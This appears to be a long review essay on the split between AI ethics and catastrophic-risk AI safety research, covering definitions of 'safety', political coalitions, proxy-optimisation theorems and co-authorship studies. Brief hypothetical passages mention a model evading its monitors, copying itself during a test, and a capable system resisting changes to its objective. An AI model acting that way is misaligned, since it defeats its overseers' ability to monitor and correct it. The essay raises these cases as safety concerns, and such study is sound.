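Albergotti applied the point to the American AI Safety Institute, then new, whose mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. He asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off staff, check products and cut carbon emissions. He argued that no single agency has the capacity for all of that.

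This is a strong argument for specialised offices, but it does not settle which office a government should open. The United States also has agencies for workplace discrimination and product safety, and few people would say that workplace inspectors make them unnecessary. Someone who wants fair lending could accept Yudkowsky's distinction and ask for a separate, well-funded body. The conflict is sharper when a government will fund only one office.

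### Political company

Albergotti also reported that, after a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI, one attendee worried that combining contested subjects such as content moderation with uncontested ones such as bioweapons could turn the whole agenda into what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that the confusion of extinction with image diversity was "purposeful" and helped people obsessed with diversity programmes.

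Krueger thinks something like this has since happened. He writes that the Trump administration and technology interests used AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss common fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This association was easy to make because early safety work on language models had focused on racial and gender bias. According to Krueger, the attack led to some rebranding as "AI security", but he is not sure how well it has worked overall. He also mentions later studies that found models biased against conservatives, which gives both parties a reason to care about bias.

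Other broad causes have brought the parties together. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the opposition, which included Bernie Sanders on the left, union leaders, religious conservatives, and Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo a new law to protect children. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

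Child protection has about as little to do with loss of control as image diversity does, yet it gave conservatives a reason to defend AI regulation. The political danger therefore seems to come from particular issues rather than from the number of issues on the agenda. A coalition could choose its issues accordingly, though ethics scholars would dislike an agenda that omitted racial bias because the topic was unpopular with one party.

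*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries on political messages about AI and jobs. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action. Support for the most extreme petitions fell, so opinion became less polarised. These results are somewhat reassuring for people who fear polarisation, but they give less support to the hope that anger about jobs will drive a movement. The experiments concerned economic effects, and messages about bias or extinction might work differently.

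### Two histories of "AI safety"

Alondra Nelson, who had co-written the *Science* article on sociotechnical safety, told Albergotti that the critics had the history backwards. She said that academic researchers first defined the problem of safe algorithmic systems, that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work, and that this work had always defined safety broadly. In her account, the change came with the British AI Safety Institute, announced in autumn 2023, which tried to narrow these efforts to technical questions about future advanced systems.

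Nelson said that Vice President Harris's speech at that time had made the broader American approach clear. That approach included young people's mental health, consumer fraud against older people and the algorithmic surveillance of workers, all concerns with some support in both parties. Nelson therefore saw broadening the term again as consistent with its history and with stated American policy.

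According to Albergotti, for most of the previous decade a small group concerned with catastrophe used "AI safety" as an informal term, and people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields.

Fearnley and Habli provide a way to compare the two accounts. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts of harm tend to expand over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The concept later spread "horizontally" to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and "vertically" to milder acts, including unintended ones.

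They start from a common definition in safety engineering, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Relative to that definition, "AI safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, so both camps' concerns are later additions to the term. It has also spread vertically to everyday emotional wellbeing, as when researchers propose testing chatbots for their effect on users' mental health.

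I would put less weight on that result than it first seems to deserve.

Fearnley and Habli compare an engineering definition with recent quotations but do not track how people used the phrase from year to year, so they cannot show who used it first. Treating extinction as a new kind of harm is also odd, since killing everyone plainly harms human health. They answer that existential risk includes the loss of human autonomy and meaning. That answer holds for a future in which people survive without power, but a nuclear engineer would still recognise mass death as a safety problem more readily than unfair hiring.

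The documents they quote are a better test of Nelson's claims. The British government's description of its institute's work included manipulation, influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed societal harms, including bias and disruption to jobs, alongside misuse and loss of control. Britain's written definition of safety was therefore broad, whatever the institute's staff worked on.

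Other quotations suggest that not everyone had always used "safety" broadly. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition, which would have been unnecessary if the broad meaning were already settled. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the summit's declaration had "stretched" safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

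Nelson and Albergotti seem to be describing different groups. Engineers and trust-and-safety teams dealt with many kinds of harm, while the catastrophic-risk community used "AI safety" as the name of its own field and, if Krueger is right, deliberately kept the term vague. This weakens the complaint that outsiders made a precise term vague, but not the practical complaint that a vague term can lead to misdirected money and staff, regardless of who used it first.

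### Is the broadening deliberate?

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk. His "guess" was that they were trying to broaden the meaning of any term for work on preventing extinction in order to kill that work.

Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this. They note that political actors sometimes stretch a concept to make an issue look more serious, and describe the expansion of "safety" as partly a tool in struggles over resources and influence. But people can use a popular word to promote their own cause without trying to destroy someone else's.

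The best support for Yudkowsky's guess would be letters, grant proposals or meeting notes in which advocates of a broad definition state that aim. Their conduct could also support it, for example if they campaigned for a broad mandate and then tried to cut the tests for loss of control, or opposed a broad mandate wherever it would bring those tests more money. Since Yudkowsky referred to "any word", they should also follow catastrophic-risk researchers from "safety" to each term that replaces it, if he is right.

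One example slightly resembles this worry. Shakeel Hashim notes in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" in 2026 for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, much as Harris had used it in 2023. But "existential" is an ordinary word for a grave threat, and a politician can use it without intending to draw attention from loss of control.

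Most of the available evidence points to other causes. Krueger says that people who feared extinction broadened the term themselves. *Public-Facing Censorship Is Safety Theater* blames companies that present worries about their own liability as concern for users. It also calls the problem "partially our fault", because many people saw OpenAI as the model of the safety camp, and OpenAI had marketed its limits on realistic faces in DALL-E as a way of minimising risk. Some ethics scholars, such as Chen, object to "AI safety" as a banner, which would be strange if they were trying to capture the term.

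Individuals may still have the motive Yudkowsky suspects, but neither his worry about dilution nor the remedy of using more specific names depends on it.

### From a broad word to a broad movement

By 2026 the argument was more about allies than definitions. In April, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* urged the safety community to join forces with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. It cited a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argued that Congress would act on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that took part would shape the result.

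One reader feared in the comments that the proposal would make safety part of a "lefty-activist omnicause" and that safety would lose the support of the populist right. Another said that unemployment was a matter of governance rather than safety, and that the organisers' rule of putting the most affected people first made no sense for a threat to everyone.

The commentator Anton Leicht had made the fullest case against such a movement the previous September, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that popular movements need demands that stay the same for years, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing. For example, a campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4 would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and measure their progress by the number of deaths, but no such figure exists for the risk of extinction. Leicht expects members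 to drift towards causes with clearer demands, such as discrimination, the environment or hostility to technology companies.

He also thinks the moratorium on state laws failed partly because senators believed the public opposition was genuine, and that such opposition would look manufactured if safety funders built the movement behind it. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

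In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht explains why allies may not help much. A group concerned about jobs has no good reason to support a policy on catastrophic risk if it can get a version that deals only with jobs. This is probably his strongest point, because it doesn't assume that the allies are hostile or confused.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026, shows how the problem can appear in legislation. It would stop data centre construction until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and prevent higher electricity bills. Hashim complains that the bill never defines "safe", and calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind it.

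However, the coalition did get existential risk into the bill, though it tied it to conditions that have nothing to do with loss of control. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* quotes a summary from Sanders's website, according to which the United States would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries unless they have laws that protect workers and the environment as well as laws that protect humanity from existential risks. Read literally, this rule would stop a country with the world's strictest controls on dangerous AI from buying the chips if its labour law was too weak.

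The bill had almost no chance of passing. Hashim concedes that populism may still be the only way to get a hearing for existential risk, but he doubts whether the coalition can last. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that some opponents of AI dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype, while some safety advocates think campaigners greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use.

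Whether safety advocates need such allies depends partly on whom they have to persuade. Alfour (2026) recalls in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that people advised the campaign group ControlAI to focus on "current issues". The group talked about extinction instead, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won the support of 112 for its campaign. The general public seems harder to persuade. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

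These results are compatible. A lawmaker can endorse a campaign after one good briefing and gives up little by doing so, whereas protesters have to give up their free time. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, held in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

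A PauseAI member writing in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* estimates that about half of those who join the group are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances, and sees a real danger of it becoming simply "an anti-AI vehicle". PauseAI accepts these members but tries to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction.

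## The case for working together despite both worries

Besides PauseAI's compromise, researchers and campaigners have proposed more general ways for the two fields to cooperate: critical bridging, a broad definition of AI safety, agreement on policies without agreement on reasons, and a political coalition against AI companies. Each addresses one of the two worries more than the other. Some catastrophic-risk researchers also think their own work needs a better account of society, regardless of what ethics scholars think of it.

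### Critical bridging

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classify relations between the two fields by engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly researchers address the other field's positions, and integration is how far they combine the concepts and methods of both.

Radical confrontation is high on engagement and low on integration. Researchers challenge the other field's entire framing of the problem, and sometimes try to discredit it. This can expose whose evidence counts and who funds what, but it can also turn into personal attacks. Disengagement, which describes most of the literature, is low on both. It spares researchers a divisive argument and lets them continue their work, but it also leaves caricatures uncorrected, such as the belief that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist or that ethics scholars deny what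 AI can do.

Under compartmentalized coexistence, the fields share a conference or a document, but one group handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. A professional body that wants to show regulators a united front may find this useful. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it permits "superficial co-optation", because people can invoke the other community's concerns as cover and carry on as before. The ethics scholars' worry therefore applies even to this seemingly friendly arrangement.

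Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, which is high on both measures. The parties state their disagreements, including those they expect to last, and work together on shared problems. They might hold adversarial workshops or jointly design an evaluation.

One proposed project would study safeguards that conflict. Methods for making a language model less toxic can bias its predictions against marginalised groups, and training a model to be both private and robust against attack is harder than achieving either alone. Under coexistence, researchers in each field would publish their own safeguards separately. In a bridging project, they would test the safeguards together and examine who is harmed by any conflict.

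This offers fair protection against co-optation, because a developer cannot take part without answering its critics and letting them influence the method. The protection is incomplete, because Young and colleagues' argument that criticism from inside an institution helps to legitimise it would also apply to a company-sponsored debate. They would also want readers to know that Kasirzadeh works at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, as the paper discloses.

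Critical bridging does less to address dilution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for sharing problems. They leave aside merging communities and worldviews, partly because separate lines of inquiry may be worth keeping. They also set aside cases where the fields' goals are incompatible, and admit that in some contexts "bridging might dilute meaningful AI governance", but don't name any. A plausible example is a legislature with a few weeks to agree on limits for the most capable models, where a long process of structured disagreement could improve the definitions but leave no time to pass a law.

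### A broad definition of safety

Another proposal is to let "AI safety" cover all of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued for this in 2025 in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of mostly peer-reviewed safety research, and found that much of that research addresses practical problems in existing systems. They thought that tying the term to extinction excluded researchers who had come to the subject by other routes, misled the public about what the field does, and could turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. They therefore expect breadth to win political support, whereas Albergotti's sources expected it to lose some.

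Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose a definition they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reach it through "conceptual engineering", which means asking what it would be best for a term to mean. They think many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked, but in practice often behave as though only catastrophes from future systems counted.

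Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the dispute is about more than terminology, because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, and whom governments treat as experts. They therefore want researchers on bias, privacy and economic harm to take part in political conversations about AI safety.

That demand would give some protection against co-optation. If a minister's safety panel has to include someone who studies workplace surveillance, companies will find it harder to confine the discussion to technical questions. The definition itself offers less protection, because it depends on a project's aim, and anyone can declare an aim. Even a filter that only hides harmful output would qualify.

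As for dilution, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. A catastrophic-risk researcher might welcome that, because if loss of control could kill everyone, work to prevent it should do well in any fair comparison. But the comparison requires estimates of how much harm each project would prevent, and the estimates for loss of control are the least certain, so people would still be drawn towards problems that are easier to measure.

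A broad term can cover different kinds of work without obscuring the differences between them. Medicine includes both dermatology and cancer research, but a health minister can still find out how much money goes to cancer because the specialties have their own names, departments and budgets. A broad definition of AI safety would need similar divisions, and Aguirre's advice to name the specific risk would be a start.

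*Risk of What* defends a middle position, in which safety covers psychological harm but not systemic harms as such, because safety engineers' methods for identifying and evaluating risks could not handle them. For example, an engineer can investigate whether a chatbot makes its users more depressed, but it is much harder to assess whether the chatbot weakens democracy. This definition would keep "safe" fairly precise, but it would also exclude much of what ethics scholars most want to discuss.

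### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow a more modest idea from constitutional law, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement". In such an agreement, people settle on a particular outcome while still disagreeing about the principles behind it. Stix and Maas thought that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI problems could cooperate on policy in this way, and that addressing the fragmentation between them had become urgent.

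Ethics scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers may both support a law that makes developers report serious incidents to a public agency, even if they disagree about how likely extinction is. The ethics scholars may support it because people who were wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system would learn what had happened. The catastrophic-risk researchers may support it because a report that a model had tried to evade its monitors would serve as a warning.

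People who fear dilution should find this the most comfortable kind of cooperation. It requires no joint budget or shared label, and the law can name loss of control explicitly. It also avoids Leicht's objection that a group concerned about jobs will prefer a policy that deals only with jobs, because when one measure addresses both concerns, a partner gains little by trying to drop one of them.

The approach leaves plenty of room for co-optation, as Stix and Maas partly recognise. In *Bridging the Gap*, they warn that a sloppy agreement may amount to one more empty principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which every company could sign. They also regard these agreements as a stopgap for cases where action is urgent and agreement on theory is a long way off, so someone who thinks AI policy can wait has less reason to accept one.

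Careful wording helps, but the disagreement about reasons tends to come back when somebody has to apply the rule. Suppose a model tries to copy itself during a test and nobody is hurt. Supporters who wanted early warnings will say the developer must report it. Those who wanted redress for victims may prefer that a small agency spend its time on cases where someone was harmed.

### A coalition against concentrated power

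The most ambitious kind of cooperation is political. An argument for it circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It held that present and future harms both arise because a few companies can make decisions affecting everyone with almost no oversight. On this view, the remedy is to curb the companies' power and slow or stop their most dangerous research, whether AI systems are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them, or are close to superintelligence. Companies are risking everyone's lives if superintelligence is close, and if it isn't, they are using grand claims about the future to excuse unreliable products.

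Supporters of such a coalition also think each field has something the other lacks. Ethics scholars have been better at countering hype, while catastrophic-risk researchers bring urgency and more interest in stopping a dangerous technology before anyone deploys it. Supporters cite solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which they say a much smaller coalition held back for a decade. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because hardly anyone was making money from geoengineering.

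A company would struggle to co-opt a movement whose purpose is to take power away from it. Dilution is the greater danger, because members with a common opponent may have different goals. If a democratic government took over the leading developers and ran them openly, someone who objects to unaccountable private power would get much of what they wanted, but a researcher who believes that nobody can control a superintelligent system would be about as worried as before. If one company instead solved the control problem completely, the researcher would worry less about losing control, but the company would be more powerful than ever.

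The same split appears over whether developers should publish their models' "weights", the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone running it needs. In the literature that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed, some researchers favour publication because it reduces dependence on a company that may change its strategy, while others fear misuse. A limit on research into the most capable systems would serve both groups, which is probably why advocates of a coalition make it central to their case.

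### Why technical safety needs a model of society

Andrew Critch, who has followed debates about existential risk for some fifteen years, argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who gets it and how they use it. This would be a reason to study society even if AI ethics did not exist.

Critch's examples come from the core of technical safety research. An obedient AI can help its user build a more powerful and unsafe AI. Interpretability tools help developers see what they are building, so they can build it faster, which may intensify a race. A truthful AI will truthfully answer someone who asks how to make a dangerous one. More generally, companies quickly use any method for making a system do what people want to improve their products, and Critch concludes that safety and alignment advances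 almost always bring powerful AI closer. This is a strong claim, based on long observation of the field rather than a count of cases.

Whether making AI more obedient does good on average depends partly on who will own the systems, what the owners will want and who could stop them. A technical researcher can reply that hardly any human misuse would be as bad as a superintelligent system that nobody controls, so these questions can be left to someone else. But that reply still depends on how likely each outcome is, and a researcher who estimates this without studying the social questions is relying on unstated assumptions about them.

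Krueger describes one such social mechanism, the "ditch of danger", in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful but remains untrustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes enormous. Krueger imagines a developer who stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, nearly all among people who get none of the money. Partial success at alignment could therefore increase the danger unless something restrains deployment.

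Lazar had made a similar point when he opened the Stanford workshop on sociotechnical safety. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, he wanted to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

Critch warns, however, that large alliances often recruit people by persuading them to blur the distinctions between "safety", "alignment" and "security", and he does not advocate grouping the work under one broad label. His warning is close to the worry about dilution. A safety team could act on his argument by hiring an economist and a sociologist without changing what it is trying to prevent. Some ethics scholars would call that co-optation too, because the team would be using their methods for its own priorities.

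### What an optimiser does to the things it leaves out

The proof that Hadfield-Menell discussed at Stanford gives catastrophic-risk researchers a more specific reason to care about who has a say. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use the word "proxy" for a goal that omits some of what its user values. Resources in their model are limited, so a machine that pursues the proxy cannot increase everything at once.

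According to their first theorem, if the machine settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it slightly without lowering its score, then use the freed resources on a feature that is in its objective. That would raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

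Suppose a housing office has 100 staff hours a week and spends *x* hours on people who apply online and *y* hours on people who come in person, so *x* + *y* = 100. Extra hours help each group less and less, and the full value of the service is √*x* + √*y*. Only online applicants fill in the satisfaction survey, so the office's scheduling software maximises √*x* alone.

| Hours online (*x*) | Hours in person (*y*) | What the software counts (√*x*) | Full value (√*x* + √*y*) |
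|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first, the software improves the service slightly, so a manager who checked the results early would approve of it. It then loses that gain and continues until nobody is at the front desk, while its own score rises at every step.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a content recommender. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but gave the optimiser only two of the four. Total value eventually fell whichever two they chose.

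How far it can fall is less certain. A second theorem shows that losses can be unlimited, but it assumes that some omitted feature can fall low enough. The sleepless video viewer's wellbeing had no lowest point, but the housing office example has one, so the damage stops at 10. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem's main condition rules out every scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies can plainly do harm on such scales.

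A floor can even leave things better overall than before. Suppose the office had been wasting most of its time, with only 16 useful hours online and 9 in person. The full value would be 4 + 3 = 7, and the software would raise it to 10. Neth therefore suggests a different condition, "Actual Balance", which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every achievable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. The office that began with 36 and 64 hours meets this condition, but the wasteful office does not.

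### When the omitted feature is a group of people

The two columns of hours already represent people. Those who come in person may be older, or have no internet at home, and the software leaves them out because they did not fill in a survey. This makes the wasteful office a disturbing case. Total value rises from 7 to 10, but the value to people who come in person falls from 3 to 0. The optimiser has succeeded by the overall measure, and no theorem about total value would show that a whole group now gets nothing.

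Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy is the deal some of them would reach without the others. The comparison is attractive, but it assumes that different people's wellbeing can be added together on a single scale, which many ethics scholars would dispute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work.

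Experts do sometimes leave groups out. The Edinburgh Futures Institute cites crash-test dummies modelled on the average man, which led to cars that killed women at higher rates, and pulse oximeters that missed dangerously low oxygen levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic. Both failures of representation led to deaths. They illustrate the theorem imperfectly, though, because nobody made women less safe in order to protect men, whereas in the housing office one group gains exactly what the other loses.

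This competition depends on the features being independent, the assumption that Valenzuela and Harding questioned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not call it independence, but they build it into their resource constraint, under which more of any feature always uses up more of the available resources. Suppose instead that the front-desk staff catch mistakes that would otherwise clog the online queue. The software would then keep some of those staff, just as an optimiser might leave the video viewer some rest.

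The office's software would keep only as many desk staff as the online applicants needed. Similarly, an excluded group whose work or health matters to everybody else would receive only enough to remain useful. Even this protection might not last. Neth points out that features that occur together today can stop occurring together when something optimises hard for one of them. If the office bought a program that caught the mistakes, its software would no longer have a reason to staff the desk.

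*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including everybody in the objective does not solve the problem, because an objective can mention every feature people care about and still trade them off at the wrong rates. If the housing software maximised 3√*x* + √*y*, it would count both groups but still give 90 hours to one and 10 to the other, for a full value of about 12.6. The paper also proves that for every efficient outcome, meaning one where no feature can rise unless another falls, some objective that rewards every feature will lead to it, however little people value that outcome.

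This closely matches the ethics scholars' complaint about token consultation, because a company could truthfully say that its system took everyone into account. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist and don't address how often training would produce one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting people revise the objective as they go. Under their assumptions, this reliably improves matters if the machine does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. At the housing office, this would mean a complaints procedure that can change the software's weights. Neth doubts the remedy because it depends on somebody noticing when things are getting worse, and the omitted features are often the ones nobody measures. The people at the empty front desk would notice, which is a practical reason, unrelated to a company's image, to give them a say.

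The remedy also requires that the system not obstruct the revisions. No complaints procedure can guarantee this if the system is capable enough to resist, and catastrophic-risk researchers worry that a broad agenda might neglect this part of the problem.

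## How much the two literatures have merged

Both worries assume that AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research are coming together. One way to check is to count how often researchers from the two fields publish together and how many papers in each field discuss the other, although these counts can't show what a company later does with the research. The counts also rely on a broad definition of "AI safety" that includes a lot of ordinary work on making models reliable.

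### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of these conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three, including FAccT and AIES, specialise in ethics or security. Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

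A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. The remaining 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author the same way, based on all of that person's papers together. They then linked people who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, to get a network of 4,564 authors.

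Roytburg and Miller measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links in this network that join two authors from the same field. That share is 83.1 per cent, and they conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

This description cannot be literally true. Just over half the authors (2,328) had mixed records. If someone with only safety papers wrote a paper with someone who had only ethics papers, the joint paper would appear on both records, so at least one would no longer be pure. Strictly pure authors therefore never collaborate across the divide, and homophily among them would be 100 per cent.

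According to the other published percentages, 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links stay within their own field. For every 1,000 links between two safety researchers, then, about 361 cross to ethics, which implies about 773 links between two ethics researchers. Same-field links therefore make up 1,773 of 2,134, or 83.1 per cent, which matches the headline figure with no links left over for a mixed group. Most likely, the calculation put people with mixed records into whichever field dominated their work.

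Researchers mostly write with people who lean the same way. The preference looks strong, since 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links fall within a field, compared with about 51 per cent under random pairing. But some of it is automatic, because co-authors share the papers that determine their labels. If two people have two papers each, and one is a joint paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), half of each person's record is already about safety.

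The number of mixed records is not a good measure of merging either. A paper on loan decisions that mentions both "explainability" and "transparency" matches both keyword lists, so everyone who wrote it gets a mixed record. Far fewer than half of these authors can be working seriously in both fields.

### How far apart the fields are

To judge whether a number like this is surprising, researchers compare it with a null model, an artificial network that lacks the pattern they are looking for. Roytburg and Miller used two null models and ran each 1,000 times. In one, they kept every collaboration but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to.

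The two fields are somewhat separate. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. The difference is modest but too large to be chance. Ethics researchers are also distant from each other, as chains of this length connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6 per cent within safety. A random ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five co-authorships of a random safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

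Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. They traced the shortest chains of collaboration between safety and ethics authors and calculated how many passed through the authors with the most collaborators.

| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Random labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
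| the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide. When the labels are random, there are no fields to bridge, but the top 1 per cent still carry 52.9 per cent of the chains. This is because some people have many co-authors, and short routes between any two groups tend to run through them.

Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile because the top 1 per cent's share of the chains drops to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. The same happens in both null models, presumably because the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, nearly all of whom are among the 100.

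A similar pattern appears inside safety research. *What holds AI safety together*, a draft analysis of 200 safety papers by a group of social science PhD students, describes a network that depends on a few researchers with several affiliations.

These results are mildly reassuring for people who fear dilution, since researchers who mainly study safety still mostly write with each other. They are less informative about co-optation, because a company can copy a field's vocabulary without co-writing a paper with anyone. The study also leaves out preprints, company reports and the Alignment Forum. The 83.1 per cent figure pools six years, so it cannot show whether the fields were closer in 2025 than in 2020.

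### Who discusses whom

Researchers can take up another field's arguments without co-writing papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such borrowing in 3,555 papers, about half from each field. For the October 2026 revision of their study, they used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement with the other field and, separately, on integration.

They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, meaning low on both scores. The other 163 papers divide as follows.

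| Mode | Papers | From safety | From ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| Critical bridging | 59 | 38 | 21 |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | 6 | 26 |

A paper scored as disengaged from the other field can still cover that field's topics. Under the model's instructions, a safety paper that also covers privacy should get the lowest engagement score unless it addresses ethics as a field. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by the risks and remedies they discuss, 28 per cent of the categories in disengaged safety papers came from the list made for ethics, and 17 per cent of those in disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list.

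Researchers in the two fields sometimes argue separately that a test may not measure what its designers think it does. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may be detecting something else, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider a joint account of this problem the largest opportunity for bridging the two fields.

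Human reviewers checked the model's classification of 272 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured agreement between the reviewers and the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was initially a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, then rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the reviewers saw the model's reasons. The reasons may have alerted them to passages they had missed, but people also tend to defer to a well-written justification, so the initial scores are a better guide to independent agreement.

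Misclassification probably doesn't change the broad result, because only an enormous error rate would turn 95 per cent into a minority. The counts for the small categories are much less reliable. If just 2 per cent of the papers classed as disengaged were misclassified, about 68 papers would belong in other categories, which is more than the whole bridging category contains.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately exclude "sociotechnical AI safety" as a category, which is the most important limit of their study for the present dispute. They say it is unclear what the term means in practice and how it differs from other safety work, which lends some support to Chen and Metcalf's complaint that people leave the word undefined. The study therefore measures relations between the two older fields. It cannot show whether researchers who adopt the new name engage with ethics more than other safety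 researchers do, or only borrow more of its language.

### Signs of co-optation

Safety papers were twice as likely as ethics papers (2.71 versus 1.36 per cent) to place the other field's concerns beside their own agenda without engaging with its arguments. Co-optation would produce a difference in this direction.

This is still weak evidence, because the difference is only 24 papers and the same category could include both a conscientious survey with a chapter on fairness and a company paper that mentions fairness for show. The figures also don't separate company researchers from academics, although the accusation is mainly about companies. Safety researchers also wrote more of the bridging papers, 38 against 21 by ethics researchers, while ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Safety researchers seem more willing than ethics researchers to bring in the other field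 in any way short of attacking it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared word frequencies and found participatory methods, intersectional fairness and institutional transparency only among ethics papers. If safety researchers were adopting the language of ethics wholesale, these terms would appear in their papers too. This counts against co-optation of that vocabulary in the research literature, though a company's public statements could be quite different.

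Ethics scholars also fear that their demands about power will disappear once cooperation begins. In one small comparison, 7 of 26 ethics papers that confront safety research discuss public oversight with enforceable authority, compared with 1 of 21 that bridge the fields. Scholars who want to cooperate may leave such demands out, or those who make them may not want to cooperate.

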